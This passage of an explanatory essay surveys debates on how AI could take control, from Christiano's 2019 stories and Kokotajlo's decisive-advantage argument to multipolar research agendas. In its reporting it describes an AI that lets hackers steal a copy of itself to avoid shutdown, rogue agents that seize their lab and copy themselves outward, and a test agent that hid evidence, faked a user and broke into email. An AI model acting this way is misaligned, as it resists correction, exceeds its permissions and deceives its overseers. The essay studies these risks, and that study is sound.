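Richard Ngo questioned the central step of the second story. The systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so he thought they would have reason to police one another and make society more robust. He compared such a catastrophe to every world leader launching a coup at the same moment. The world might not recover, but that does not make the coups likely, because the leaders have no way to coordinate them or to hold one another to a bargain afterwards.

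Wei Dai, who was not sure he understood the step either, suggested several reasons why a system might still prefer a catastrophe. It might expect humans to organize and take back the influence they had lost. It might be able to seize human property in the confusion, or expect frightened people to give it more power to handle the emergency. He did not think this required much coordination. In China's warlord era, in the early twentieth century, many military commanders became independent rulers around the same time without a strong agreement among them. In his view, the main reason today's world leaders don't launch coups is that they would gain little, especially in rich democracies, because they already have power and it's unclear what they would do with more.

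The warlords are a good example of how separate actors can respond to the same event without a shared plan. When a central government weakens, each commander can see that it can no longer punish him and act without consulting the others. A war or cyberattack could give AI systems the same signal. The example fits the rest of Christiano's story less well, because the warlords fought one another and the country later had a central government again. They also needed people as soldiers and taxpayers, while a fully automated army would not.

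Ngo answered that it depended on whether a group of systems could cause a catastrophe, and benefit from it, while other systems opposed them. This seemed difficult to him if each system had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Dai asked whether systems would not gain that much power sooner or later if alignment stayed unsolved. He saw one main alternative, in which the systems expect to gain almost everything anyway and so have no reason to start a conflict. He considered this almost as bad, because humans would still lose most of the future.

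Ngo thought the threshold probably would be crossed, but he was very uncertain. He thought it depended partly on whether attack is easier than defence, how many powerful systems are mostly aligned, and how willing the others are to take risks. He mainly doubted that things would go wrong in this particular way. When he reread the essay later, he lowered his confidence in the scenario. He found the essay too vague to tell a recoverable shock from an irrecoverable one, and asked whether AI would need control of armies or of basic infrastructure, and how well the systems would have to cooperate to stop humans from dealing with them one at a time.

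A commenter called niplav raised a related problem. Each system has an incentive to move before the others, but a system that moves too early alerts humans to the danger. A "collective treacherous turn" therefore seemed to need a lot of coordination among systems of very different ability. Christiano's shock partly answers this by giving all the systems the same moment to act, but it doesn't explain why well-informed systems wouldn't expose the early movers in return for more trust.

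Evidence from 2026 is only indirectly relevant to Ngo's question, which was about separate systems with established positions to protect. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) describe groups of AI agents at OpenAI that worked together over the summer to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. Agents can evidently organize themselves without being asked, but these agents were part of one company's experiments and had little to lose.

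### Agents in both stories

Many readers assumed that the first story involved narrow tools that optimize a number without understanding the world, and that only the second involved agents with goals of their own. Ngo criticized the first story on that basis in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021), asking how narrow tools could stop people from correcting them.

Christiano replied in the comments that he had not meant to draw any such distinction. The systems in the first story can understand the world as well as those in the second. It is developers who work by trial and error, because they don't understand what happens inside the systems and have to choose among them by their results. The stories differ in whether developers manage to get what they measure, and he expected reality to be a mixture of the two. A police system might pursue low crime figures, or something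 unrelated that happened to produce low figures in training, and he thought it did not much matter which.

Ngo said that he was much more sympathetic to the argument once he understood it this way. The two then found a narrower disagreement about what systems learn from their training. Ngo distinguished feedback that is easy enough to collect for training from feedback that shows only later whether a system is doing a good job. The city might train its police AI on officers' weekly ratings, then check it against an independent survey after a year. Ngo saw no reason why the AI would have learned to game a survey it had never trained on.

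Christiano expected this gap to be small, because developers would look for training methods that also produced good results on the yearly survey and discard the rest. Both kinds of feedback are measurements, while what people really want is much harder to define. A system that still works after a year might fail over a hundred years. Ngo thought selecting systems by their results over a year was too slow to have much effect. They would therefore behave well for that long only if developers had designed their training well or the systems were deliberately deceiving people. He also thought a system might naturally learn to do what people intend, because early in its training it would be bad at fooling them. Christiano thought it at least as natural for a system to learn to do whatever people would rate highly.

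Ngo asked why people could not keep working on alignment and replace the faulty systems later. Christiano answered that the problem might be very hard and that change would be accelerating. Serious investment might begin only five to ten years before AI transformed everything. When people tried to replace the systems, they might fail, so the whimper could still end abruptly. He added that he had been wrong to leave out what happens after AI progress becomes extremely fast. In a later remark, which a commenter quoted under the original essay, he described catastrophic versions of the first story as a kind of misaligned power-seeking and said this was the main way its problems would become permanent.

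With these clarifications, the two stories are closer than their titles suggest. Poor measurements can give humans an increasingly inaccurate picture of what their institutions are doing. But the damage generally becomes permanent only if something stops humans from repairing it, and in Christiano's later account that is usually AI systems holding on to power. The first story by itself mostly explains why people might not notice the damage in time.

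### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded, and has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a series hosted by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that his main message was that the risk of AI taking over in the next three years is high. He said there was meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months.

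Christiano defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and "call[ing] the shots" as humans do today. Anyone who tried to stop them, even the American president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he compared the risk of takeover within three years to a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk for the coming year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and considerably above 10 percent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current course.

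These estimates don't fit easily with the long, gradual decline that many readers found in the 2019 essay. Christiano now thinks people are most likely to lose control during a rapid intelligence explosion, as AI takes over AI research. Häggström's *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) summarizes the scenario from the interview, in which a group of rogue agents gain effective control of the AI company that built them and copy themselves to the outside world. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government.

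That is much nearer to the image Christiano rejected in 2019, and it begins inside an AI lab, where he had said a fast takeoff would put the problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing, so the scenario doesn't show that he has simply changed his mind about how AI fails. His view of takeoff speed has clearly changed, though, and a single company's AI could now gain the kind of lead over rivals that his 2018 essay made seem so hard to get.

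Other parts of the lectures are closer to the 2019 stories. Christiano described an AI gaming its task in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. As Field recounts it, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done and created a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email. The agent treated a person as an obstacle to its score, as the automated police eventually do. Nothing in the incident suggests that the agent was seeking lasting power, so the incident supports the first story more than the second.

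He also repeated the point he had made to Shulman, that AI could win before it was able to defeat a united humanity. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) quotes him as saying that an AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government tried to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI was dangerous or the government was abusing its power.

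Steckler (2026) takes AI risks seriously but argues, in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, that rogue AI is unlikely to overthrow governments by military force, because hard power is much more difficult to seize than the scenarios suggest. He wants safety advocates to concentrate instead on poorly controlled AI in the armed forces, which he considers a large and present danger. His argument applies most strongly to a sudden takeover by AI that starts with no weapons. It applies less to Christiano's 2019 stories, in which armies and police forces have spent years handing their work to AI before anything goes wrong, so the systems that stop obeying are already in place.

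## Whether a gradual takeoff can still produce one winner, 2019 to 2020

Kokotajlo (August 2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a single project could take over the world even if Christiano was right that AI would improve gradually. Many people had concluded otherwise, often citing Christiano. They expected innovations to spread between projects through trade and theft, the leader's rivals to remain nearly as strong, and coalitions to form against the leader.

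Kokotajlo assumed, as Christiano had said, that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". If so, he thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) if it chose to. He did not expect a human group to use a DSA to conquer the world, but he worried that a misaligned AI inside the leading project would. He hoped that a project with an aligned AI might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AI projects.

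### Thirty years of industrial progress

Kokotajlo's argument starts from military history. He borrowed the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time, and applied it to countries at war. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above both Poland and the entire world of 1910. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships. A fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have taken over the world as it had been 30 years earlier.

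No country ever had a 30-year lead over its contemporaries, so the great powers kept one another in check. But if progress runs 10 times as fast as it did in the industrial era, a 3-year lead is equivalent to a 30-year lead then, and if it runs 100 times as fast, a lead of about 0.3 years is enough to match it. Leads of that length are common among technology projects.

One reader doubted the historical part of this argument, saying that the German army of 1939 would have run out of fuel and steel for its tanks because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied enough. Kokotajlo thought the army would have captured western Europe's factories before that happened, though he admitted he was only an "armchair general". The same reader pointed to Afghanistan, where the United States had roughly the advantage in weapons that Kokotajlo described and still failed politically. Another reader noted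 that a company with a 30-year lead in AI software is very different from a country with a 30-year lead in everything, because the company still depends on the materials and factories of its own time.

### Hoarding ideas

People often told Kokotajlo that to get so far ahead, a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a simple model in which each project chooses whether to publish its discoveries or keep them secret, and can use everything public plus its own secrets.

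Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leading project has 100 secret ones, and its nearest rival has 50. Each year, a project discovers new ideas equal to 10 percent of the ones it can use, which are the public ideas and its own secret ones. The leader finds 110 in the first year and the rival finds 105, so if both keep them secret, the gap grows from 50 to 55. Twenty other projects may together discover far more than the leader does, but the rival can't use their secret ideas either.

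Leaks and spies could close the gap, but Kokotajlo did not expect them to become 10 or 100 times as effective, because people would still work in the same kinds of institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also did not expect the pressure to make money to increase that much. DeepMind was losing something like a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept paying. He thought a project could survive on such support for about five years. He also thought it was much easier to keep technology from leaking out of one AI project than out of a whole economy. Britain had tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but smugglers carried out blueprints and skilled workers left.

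In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. They keep using public research but stop publishing their own. The leader starts a year ahead of the next project, and spying, sales and leaks may cut this to six months about halfway through the takeoff, when progress is already very fast. Kokotajlo equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. That estimate is too high, because six months at 10 to 100 times the industrial pace equals only 5 to 50 years. By his own standard of 30 years, the lead would be decisive only if progress ran at least 60 times as fast as the industrial pace.

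He also considered the objection that the other projects could form a coalition and shut the leader out. He replied that AI research is harder to pool than trade is, because it depends on a few very able people talking face to face. A coalition that succeeded would in effect be one large project, which could then gain the decisive advantage itself.

Christiano disagreed with most of this in the comments. He thought AI progress came mainly from computing power, energy, data and ordinary software, and that a coalition would look like the world economy. He argued that a company that sells its technology can buy more computers with the proceeds, so in a booming economy one that keeps its technology to itself will soon be poor by comparison. DeepMind could go without sales in 2019 partly because it had little of great value to sell. Wei Dai suggested that a company could sell services while keeping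 its methods secret, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax the whole economy to pay for a secret project, whose budget would grow with the economy.

### The mistake

Kokotajlo intended to write a better version. While working on his replies, he found that a central step in his argument was wrong. As far as he could tell, none of his critics had noticed. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

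Suppose a project has 100 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals gain 100 ideas a year. The project is one year ahead. Then everyone's research speeds up tenfold. The rivals now gain 1,000 ideas a year, so the same 100 ideas put the project only 0.1 years ahead. But the lead it needs to be decisive has also fallen, from 30 years to 3, so the project still has one thirtieth of a decisive lead.

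Suppose reaching the target takes 3,000 ideas, which is 30 years of work at 100 ideas a year or 3 years at 1,000 a year. In the 2019 argument, the required time shrank while the project's lead in years stayed the same. But to maintain a one-year lead when progress becomes ten times faster, the project has to keep ten times as many ideas to itself.

A gradual takeoff can still produce one winner, but only if every project keeps all its discoveries to itself. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If instead 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

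| New ideas a year | Decisive lead | Lead if all projects hoard everything | Lead if the gap stays at 100 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 3 years | 1 year | 0.1 years |
| 10,000 | 0.3 years | 1 year | 0.01 years |

The original argument works in the third column, where the leader passes the threshold between the second and third rows. In the fourth column, the leader never gets any closer to the threshold. Real projects would fall between these two cases, and the more widely research is shared, the closer they are to the fourth column. Kokotajlo wrote that if a leader produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a 3-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

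One reader thought the flaw affected only the details of the argument, but Kokotajlo disagreed. He said a gradual takeoff could still produce a decisive advantage, but his corrected argument pointed to "something close to the opposite conclusion", because spreading research across many projects automatically works against any one of them. He accepted another reader's suggestion that leaks and spying, which depend on people, might speed up less than the technology itself, so he still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely in an AI takeoff than in earlier periods of acceleration.

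### Ways one project could still win

Kokotajlo kept his claims that the time needed for a decisive lead shrinks as progress speeds up and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common. Three further points left room for a single winner.

Christiano had conceded one of them in the 2019 comments, agreeing that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He objected to the idea that a company could do it. He pointed out that a project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending, and would be more like a coalition of states.

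Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the American government, rather than fighting it, through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods, all improved by AI. He usually assumed that the company's own AI systems had already taken it over. If a company can capture a government this way, Christiano's concession about states matters much more, because whoever captures a leading state also gets its lead.

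The research might also be unevenly distributed. Kokotajlo thought that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a DSA. He gave no calculation, but by the numbers above, whether he was right seems to depend on the pace of research. If the company hoards 30 percent of all new ideas and its rivals hoard none, it needs ten years to collect 3,000 at the tenfold pace and one year at the hundredfold pace.

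### The conquistadors

Another reader of the 2019 post had pointed out that the 30-year figure came from great powers, while an AI project spending a billion dollars a year was about one hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy. The project would have to double about 17 times to match the world economy, and the reader thought most of the mystery was how it would do that. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés had also started with a tiny fraction of the resources of the region he conquered.

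In March 2020 Kokotajlo wrote about this at length on the AI Impacts website. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, against an empire of several million people. Two years later he attacked its capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the still larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor at their first meeting. The Portuguese commander Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers. By 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, although his opponents sometimes had more cannon.

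Kokotajlo attributed these conquests to technology and diplomatic cunning that were better, but not enormously better, than the defenders'. An AI might similarly need only a moderate advantage. He suggested imagining a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers, rather than a war between humans and robots. In this scenario, the side with AI advisers wins, and the advisers are in charge by the end.

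Several readers thought disease was the real explanation. Kokotajlo, who stressed that he was no historian, answered that smallpox reached Mexico only when Cortés was well into his conquest, that it killed his allies too, and that plague played no part in Afonso's success. But civil war and epidemic clearly helped Pizarro. The cases are better evidence that a small force can exploit a divided society than that it could defeat a stable one.

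The conquistadors also fought among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men later fought in a civil war. None of them had a decisive advantage over the other Europeans. Kokotajlo expected that AI systems could likewise conquer the world "while competing fiercely with each other", so their advantage over humanity matters more than any one system's advantage over its rivals.

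### Points of no return

By the time he reviewed his 2019 argument, Kokotajlo had become less interested in whether anyone would gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) than in when people would lose the ability to prevent a disaster. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) called this the *point of no return* and defined it as the day on which people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. It might come years before any AI controls a government.

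He gave three examples. In one, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it and other developers are about to release their own. In another, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that politicians will not slow them down, while safety research falls behind. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion. Propaganda has made politics so tribal that no government or company will listen to a warning.

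Only the first example includes a superhuman AI, and none requires one system to be far ahead of the rest. The idea is therefore much broader than a DSA, but also harder to define precisely. In a closing caveat, Kokotajlo acknowledged that influence might be lost over several years, and that the loss might already have begun. One critic thought this deserved more attention. If influence always declines gradually, any single date is only an approximation.

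The idea also changed how Kokotajlo thought about measuring takeoff. Christiano's test of a slow takeoff uses the growth of world output, but Kokotajlo argued that safety depends on how events unfold before the point of no return, which could come before that growth accelerates. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers but might be worth it to a political faction. Building factories and replacing old firms takes years, while a misaligned AI may only have to convince the authorities that its safeguards work, at a time when many respected people already believe they do.

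Kokotajlo described two cases in which Christiano's test gives the wrong impression:

- A government and a technology company requisition the country's largest computing centres and build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It soon talks its way past its opponents. Because it is so expensive, output later passes through a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling. The takeoff counts as slow, even though the danger arose in a single project.
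- Useful inventions take years to reach the market. Many companies have strong AI, smaller failures give plenty of warning and the public is alarmed. By the time the inventions affect the economy, much better AI exists, and growth leaps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent. The takeoff counts as fast, although people had most of the advantages they hope for from a slow one.

Kokotajlo proposed judging a takeoff by those advantages directly. He would ask whether smaller failures come first, how much the leading systems differ from one another, how worried people are, how many projects are near the front, and how far the world has already changed. These questions are closer to what people want to know, though he admitted that there is no exact test for them.

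Kokotajlo found a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output had not clearly departed from its long-term trend, and its growth sped up only around 1850. Christiano replied that growth was already exceptional by 1700. Britain's population, for instance, grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39 percent a year over the next two centuries, both high rates for the time. Kokotajlo granted that the precedent supported him less than he had thought. Christiano still expected output to accelerate before the point of no return, because he thought companies could turn new AI into products much faster than they had with earlier technologies.

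### Kokotajlo's view since 2021

At the end of his review, Kokotajlo wrote that the most plausible disaster he could think of was perhaps a version of Christiano's second story. He advised anyone surprised by this to reread the story and ask what phrases like "correlated automation failure" were euphemisms for. When a reader asked what he had in mind, he described powerful AI systems deciding it was time to defect and join a new coalition in which they would be in charge, which he compared to a coup or a revolution. He thought he and Christiano might disagree less than he had supposed.

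Kokotajlo again imagined a leading project in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario he co-wrote after working at OpenAI and published through his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. In it, the competitors of an American company called OpenBrain start 3 to 9 months behind. Later, China's leading company is two months behind. AI makes OpenBrain's research 25 times as fast as it would otherwise be, but the Chinese company's only 10 times as fast, so the Chinese company would need five months to do the research OpenBrain does in two. Officials on both sides expect small differences in AI to become critical military gaps. The lead grows because so much of the research happens inside one company, an exception Kokotajlo had allowed for in 2021.

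His group, the AI Futures Project, also explored a closer race in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where two American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain's misaligned AI fears that its developers will shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The copy and the leading Chinese AI then merge into a single entity, much as two companies would.

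Kokotajlo's AI timelines have recently become much shorter. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo and his coauthors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. As late as August 2026, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, would arrive before 2029. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, now all expect the superhuman researcher in 2027 unless developers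 deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and warn that China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and perhaps the system itself.

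## Research agendas for a world of many AI systems, 2019 to 2020

While Kokotajlo and Christiano debated whether one project could still win, other researchers planned for a world with no single winner. If many AI systems act at once, making each one safe individually may not be enough, because the systems and their owners will also compete, bargain and make threats. In 2019 and 2020, several groups set out research agendas on this problem.

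### Harm from incentives

Analysts at the time usually divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this left out *structural risk*, in which a technology changes people's incentives in a way that leads to harm, even if it works as intended and nobody misuses it. They gave the example of Europe's railways before the First World War. On one prominent but still disputed account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize either quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped spread a war that many countries entered for defensive reasons.

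AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each country keeping enough weapons to strike back after an attack. If AI helps a rival track submarines and mobile missiles, a country may feel it has to fire first in a crisis, and the resulting war might not involve any AI weapons.

Incentives can also contribute to what looks like an accident. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

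Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what triggered the slide. Laws and regulators can change the incentives within a country, but no authority can do this between countries, so a government may adopt risky autonomous weapons because it expects its enemies to.

Structural risk overlaps with accidents and misuse. The Uber crash was an accident, but it also resulted from a decision by particular engineers and from competition. In a later discussion of *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah said that calling something an accident can still assign blame, as with Boeing's 737 MAX, whereas calling it "structural" suggests that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. "Structural" suits an arms race that nobody wanted, but it could also be used to excuse a company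 that took an avoidable risk.

Structural risk doesn't require AI to have an advantage over anyone. In the nuclear example, people still control all the weapons.

### Why two AI systems might fight

The Center on Long-Term Risk is a research group that tries to prevent suffering on a cosmic scale. It considers conflict one of the most likely causes, because a powerful AI might threaten to create suffering to extort something from those who want to prevent it. In December 2019 Jesse Clifton, a researcher there, published an agenda called *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. It covers wars, coercion and other situations in which everyone ends up worse off than they could have been, whether the AI systems involved are misaligned or doing exactly what their owners want.

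War is puzzling if both sides are rational, because it destroys resources they could have shared. Suppose two AI negotiators, A and B, can divide 100 units of resources. If they fight, the war destroys 30 units and the winner takes the other 70. If both believe A has a 70 percent chance of winning, war is worth 49 units to A and 21 to B. Both would prefer any split that gives A between 49 and 79 units to war.

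Now suppose that A puts its chance of winning at 70 percent and B puts its own at 80 percent. A will demand at least 49 units and B at least 56. These demands add up to 105, so no split satisfies both. They fight because at least one of them is too optimistic, even though neither has a decisive strategic advantage.

In this example, war breaks out whenever the two estimates add up to more than about 143 percent. A more destructive war would make peace easier. If fighting left only 60 units, A would demand at least 42 and B at least 48, so they could reach a deal. Clifton's agenda, first published under the name of the Effective Altruism Foundation, cites a more general result. In one model of bargaining between two countries that don't know each other's strength, a peaceful settlement exists only if war is costly enough.

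A and B could avoid the war by comparing their evidence, but each has a reason to hide its weaknesses and exaggerate its strengths. Clifton suggested that they might use a simulation of the war that both trusted. If they could not divide the prize, they could award it to the winner of one simulated war instead of fighting a real one. But they would first have to agree on the simulation, which could lead to another dispute.

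Even when two sides agree about the odds of winning a war, they may not be able to trust each other's promises. Suppose A has a 70 percent chance of winning this year but only a 30 percent chance next year. B offers A 60 units in return for peace. Next year, war will be worth only 21 units to A, so B could cut its offer to 25. Unless B can bind itself to the original offer, A may do better by attacking now. Like Sotala's desperate AIs, it would attack because it expects to fall behind.

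### Threats and commitments

AI systems might be better than people at making binding promises, because they could alter their own programs or build successors with fixed instructions. Clifton's agenda includes a demonstration by the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz of how this could help. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do best together if both cooperate, but each does better by betraying the other. In Tennenholtz's demonstration, each player submits a program that reads the other's program and cooperates only if the two are identical. A player who changes the program to betray the other loses the other's cooperation, so neither has a reason to change it. In practice, the players would also have to check that each machine actually runs the program submitted for it.

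The same ability could make threats more dangerous. Carrying out a threat after the victim has refused usually leaves the threatener worse off, so a rational victim might ignore the threat. It is harder to ignore if the threatener has already bound itself to carry it out. This gives each side a reason to commit first, like a driver who throws away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. In a later agenda, the Center (CLR) describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may commit before either learns that the demands are incompatible.

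Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, showed that such a clash could also come from different beliefs. Suppose a victim would lose 10 units by giving in to a threat and 100 if the threat were carried out. The victim should give in if it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that the threatener has committed to carrying it out. The threatener believes the victim puts this chance at 20 percent, so it commits. The victim actually puts it at 5 percent and refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat. Testing either system alone might not reveal the problem, so Clifton wanted developers to coordinate on how their systems would bargain and form beliefs about one another.

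One of the agenda's more unusual proposals is a *surrogate goal*, which an AI adopts to draw threats away from what it values. For example, an AI that protects a hospital's records might commit to paying just as much to save a file of random numbers. If the file is slightly easier to threaten, an extortionist will threaten that instead, and carrying out the threat will hurt nobody. However, the extortionist has to believe that the AI would pay, and the AI might then want another surrogate goal to protect the first.

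Shah doubted that this research should be a priority for people who do not consider vast suffering far worse than extinction. He thought an AI that didn't care about humans was a more likely danger, and that technical work could address it more directly. Clifton acknowledged that a better understanding of commitment could make threats more effective.

### Prepotent AI

Andrew Critch, of the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger, of the University of Montreal, concentrated on human extinction. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examined 29 areas of AI research that might help to prevent it. They wanted a definition of dangerous AI that did not assume a superintelligent agent with goals of its own, so they introduced the term *prepotent AI*. An AI system or technology is prepotent if deploying it would have two effects:

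- It would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- No group of humans could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone in the group agreed to try.

Critch and Krueger suggested that any one of three abilities might be enough to make an AI prepotent: doing better research and engineering than all the world's human experts together, copying itself faster than people could respond, or persuading nations to give up their resources. They argued that an AI could become prepotent without human-level intelligence, just as a virus can kill a much more intelligent organism because it only has to get past the immune system.

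In "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger called a prepotent AI misaligned if humans could not survive its effects. They expected prepotent AI to usually be misaligned unless people worked to prevent it. Humans need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complex food, while machines can already operate underwater and on Mars. A technology that changed the planet without regard for these needs would probably leave at least one of them unmet.

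Critch and Krueger distinguished the ways in which such a technology could come into use from the social conditions that make this more likely:

| Level | Risk type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | Uncoordinated development | One group's system gains a missing ability from an algorithm that another group has published |
| Direct route | Unrecognized prepotence | Developers don't realize how powerful their system is or will become |
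| Direct route | Unrecognized misalignment | Developers know that their system is powerful but wrongly think that it is safe |
| Direct route | Involuntary deployment | Hackers steal a dangerous system and run it |
| Direct route | Voluntary deployment | Someone releases it out of malice, indifference or confusion |
| Social condition | Unsafe development races | Competing teams neglect safety in order to win |
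| Social condition | Economic displacement | Automated companies no longer need human workers or customers |
| Social condition | Human enfeeblement | People who depend on AI lose the skills to manage dangerous technology |
| Social condition | Impaired discussion | Alarmism or party politics stops people from discussing the risk sensibly |

Economic displacement is the clearest multipolar case, and it resembles Alexander's ascended economy. Once automated companies traded only with one another, people would have no economic power over them. Critch and Krueger argued that such a machine economy could be prepotent as a whole, even though nobody had designed or deployed it as a single system. Its pollution or resource use could then make the Earth uninhabitable for humans. Critch turned this possibility into a story, the Production Web, in 2021.

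### Does prepotence amount to a decisive advantage?

Critch and Krueger's condition that no group of humans could stop the transformation resembles Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, because in both cases people lose the ability to resist. The condition is as strict as the one Shulman had used in his exchange with Christiano, since even a united humanity would fail. In a note on *ARCHES*, Critch described prepotence as a weaker property than human-level AI, but this is true only of the intelligence it requires, since a prepotent system must be extremely powerful.

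However, prepotence does not require a lead over rivals, because several equally powerful AI systems could be prepotent together. Nor does it require an agent that decides how to use its power. The holder of a DSA may leave it unused, but a prepotent technology by definition transforms the world if someone deploys it, and it might do so without any plan or goal.

A DSA can also exist without prepotence. A government that conquered the world with obedient AI would have a DSA over every other country, but the AI would not be prepotent because the government's leaders could still switch it off.

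Prepotence is therefore an advantage over humanity, whether or not any system has an advantage over its rivals. It differs from a DSA because Bostrom's concept includes a holder that could dominate the world, and a technology without goals can't seek domination. But in both cases, humans can no longer change the outcome.

The definition also leaves out some dangers of a multipolar world. A technology that humans could stop by acting together is not prepotent, even if they never manage to cooperate, yet such failures to cooperate are central to structural risk. Critch and Krueger noted that humanity might die out even though it could have saved itself at every step, but they did not make such cases a main focus.

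### One human and one AI, or many of each

Critch and Krueger described the use of AI as delegation and classified it by how many human parties and AI systems are involved. In single/single delegation, one person or well-organized institution gives tasks to one system. In multi/multi delegation, many parties rely on many systems. Most technical safety research dealt with the single/single case, which is simpler but still hard.

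They argued that a single/single situation would not last long once AI became powerful. Outsiders would want some control over a powerful system, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators would also have a financial reason to sell copies, while competitors would try to build their own. They called this the *multiplicity thesis*. It is almost the reverse of Bostrom's argument, in which the first powerful system prevents others from catching up. It assumes that the first system leaves competitors enough time and freedom to respond.

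Critch and Krueger did not predict whether people would cope with many AI systems. They gave the Montreal Protocol as an encouraging example, since countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. A less encouraging example was the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing trading programs contributed to a rapid fall in the stock market. They also asked readers to imagine that half of humanity could suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might flourish, but pollution and attempts to seize power could speed up too. They thought researchers should study multi/multi delegation before society urgently needed the results.

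### Teaching AI systems to cooperate

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (December 2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed a research field to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They contrasted the "vertical" problem of getting an AI to serve its user, which alignment research mainly deals with, with the "horizontal" problem of getting several parties with different interests to work together. Researchers working on the horizontal problem take each party's basic preferences as given.

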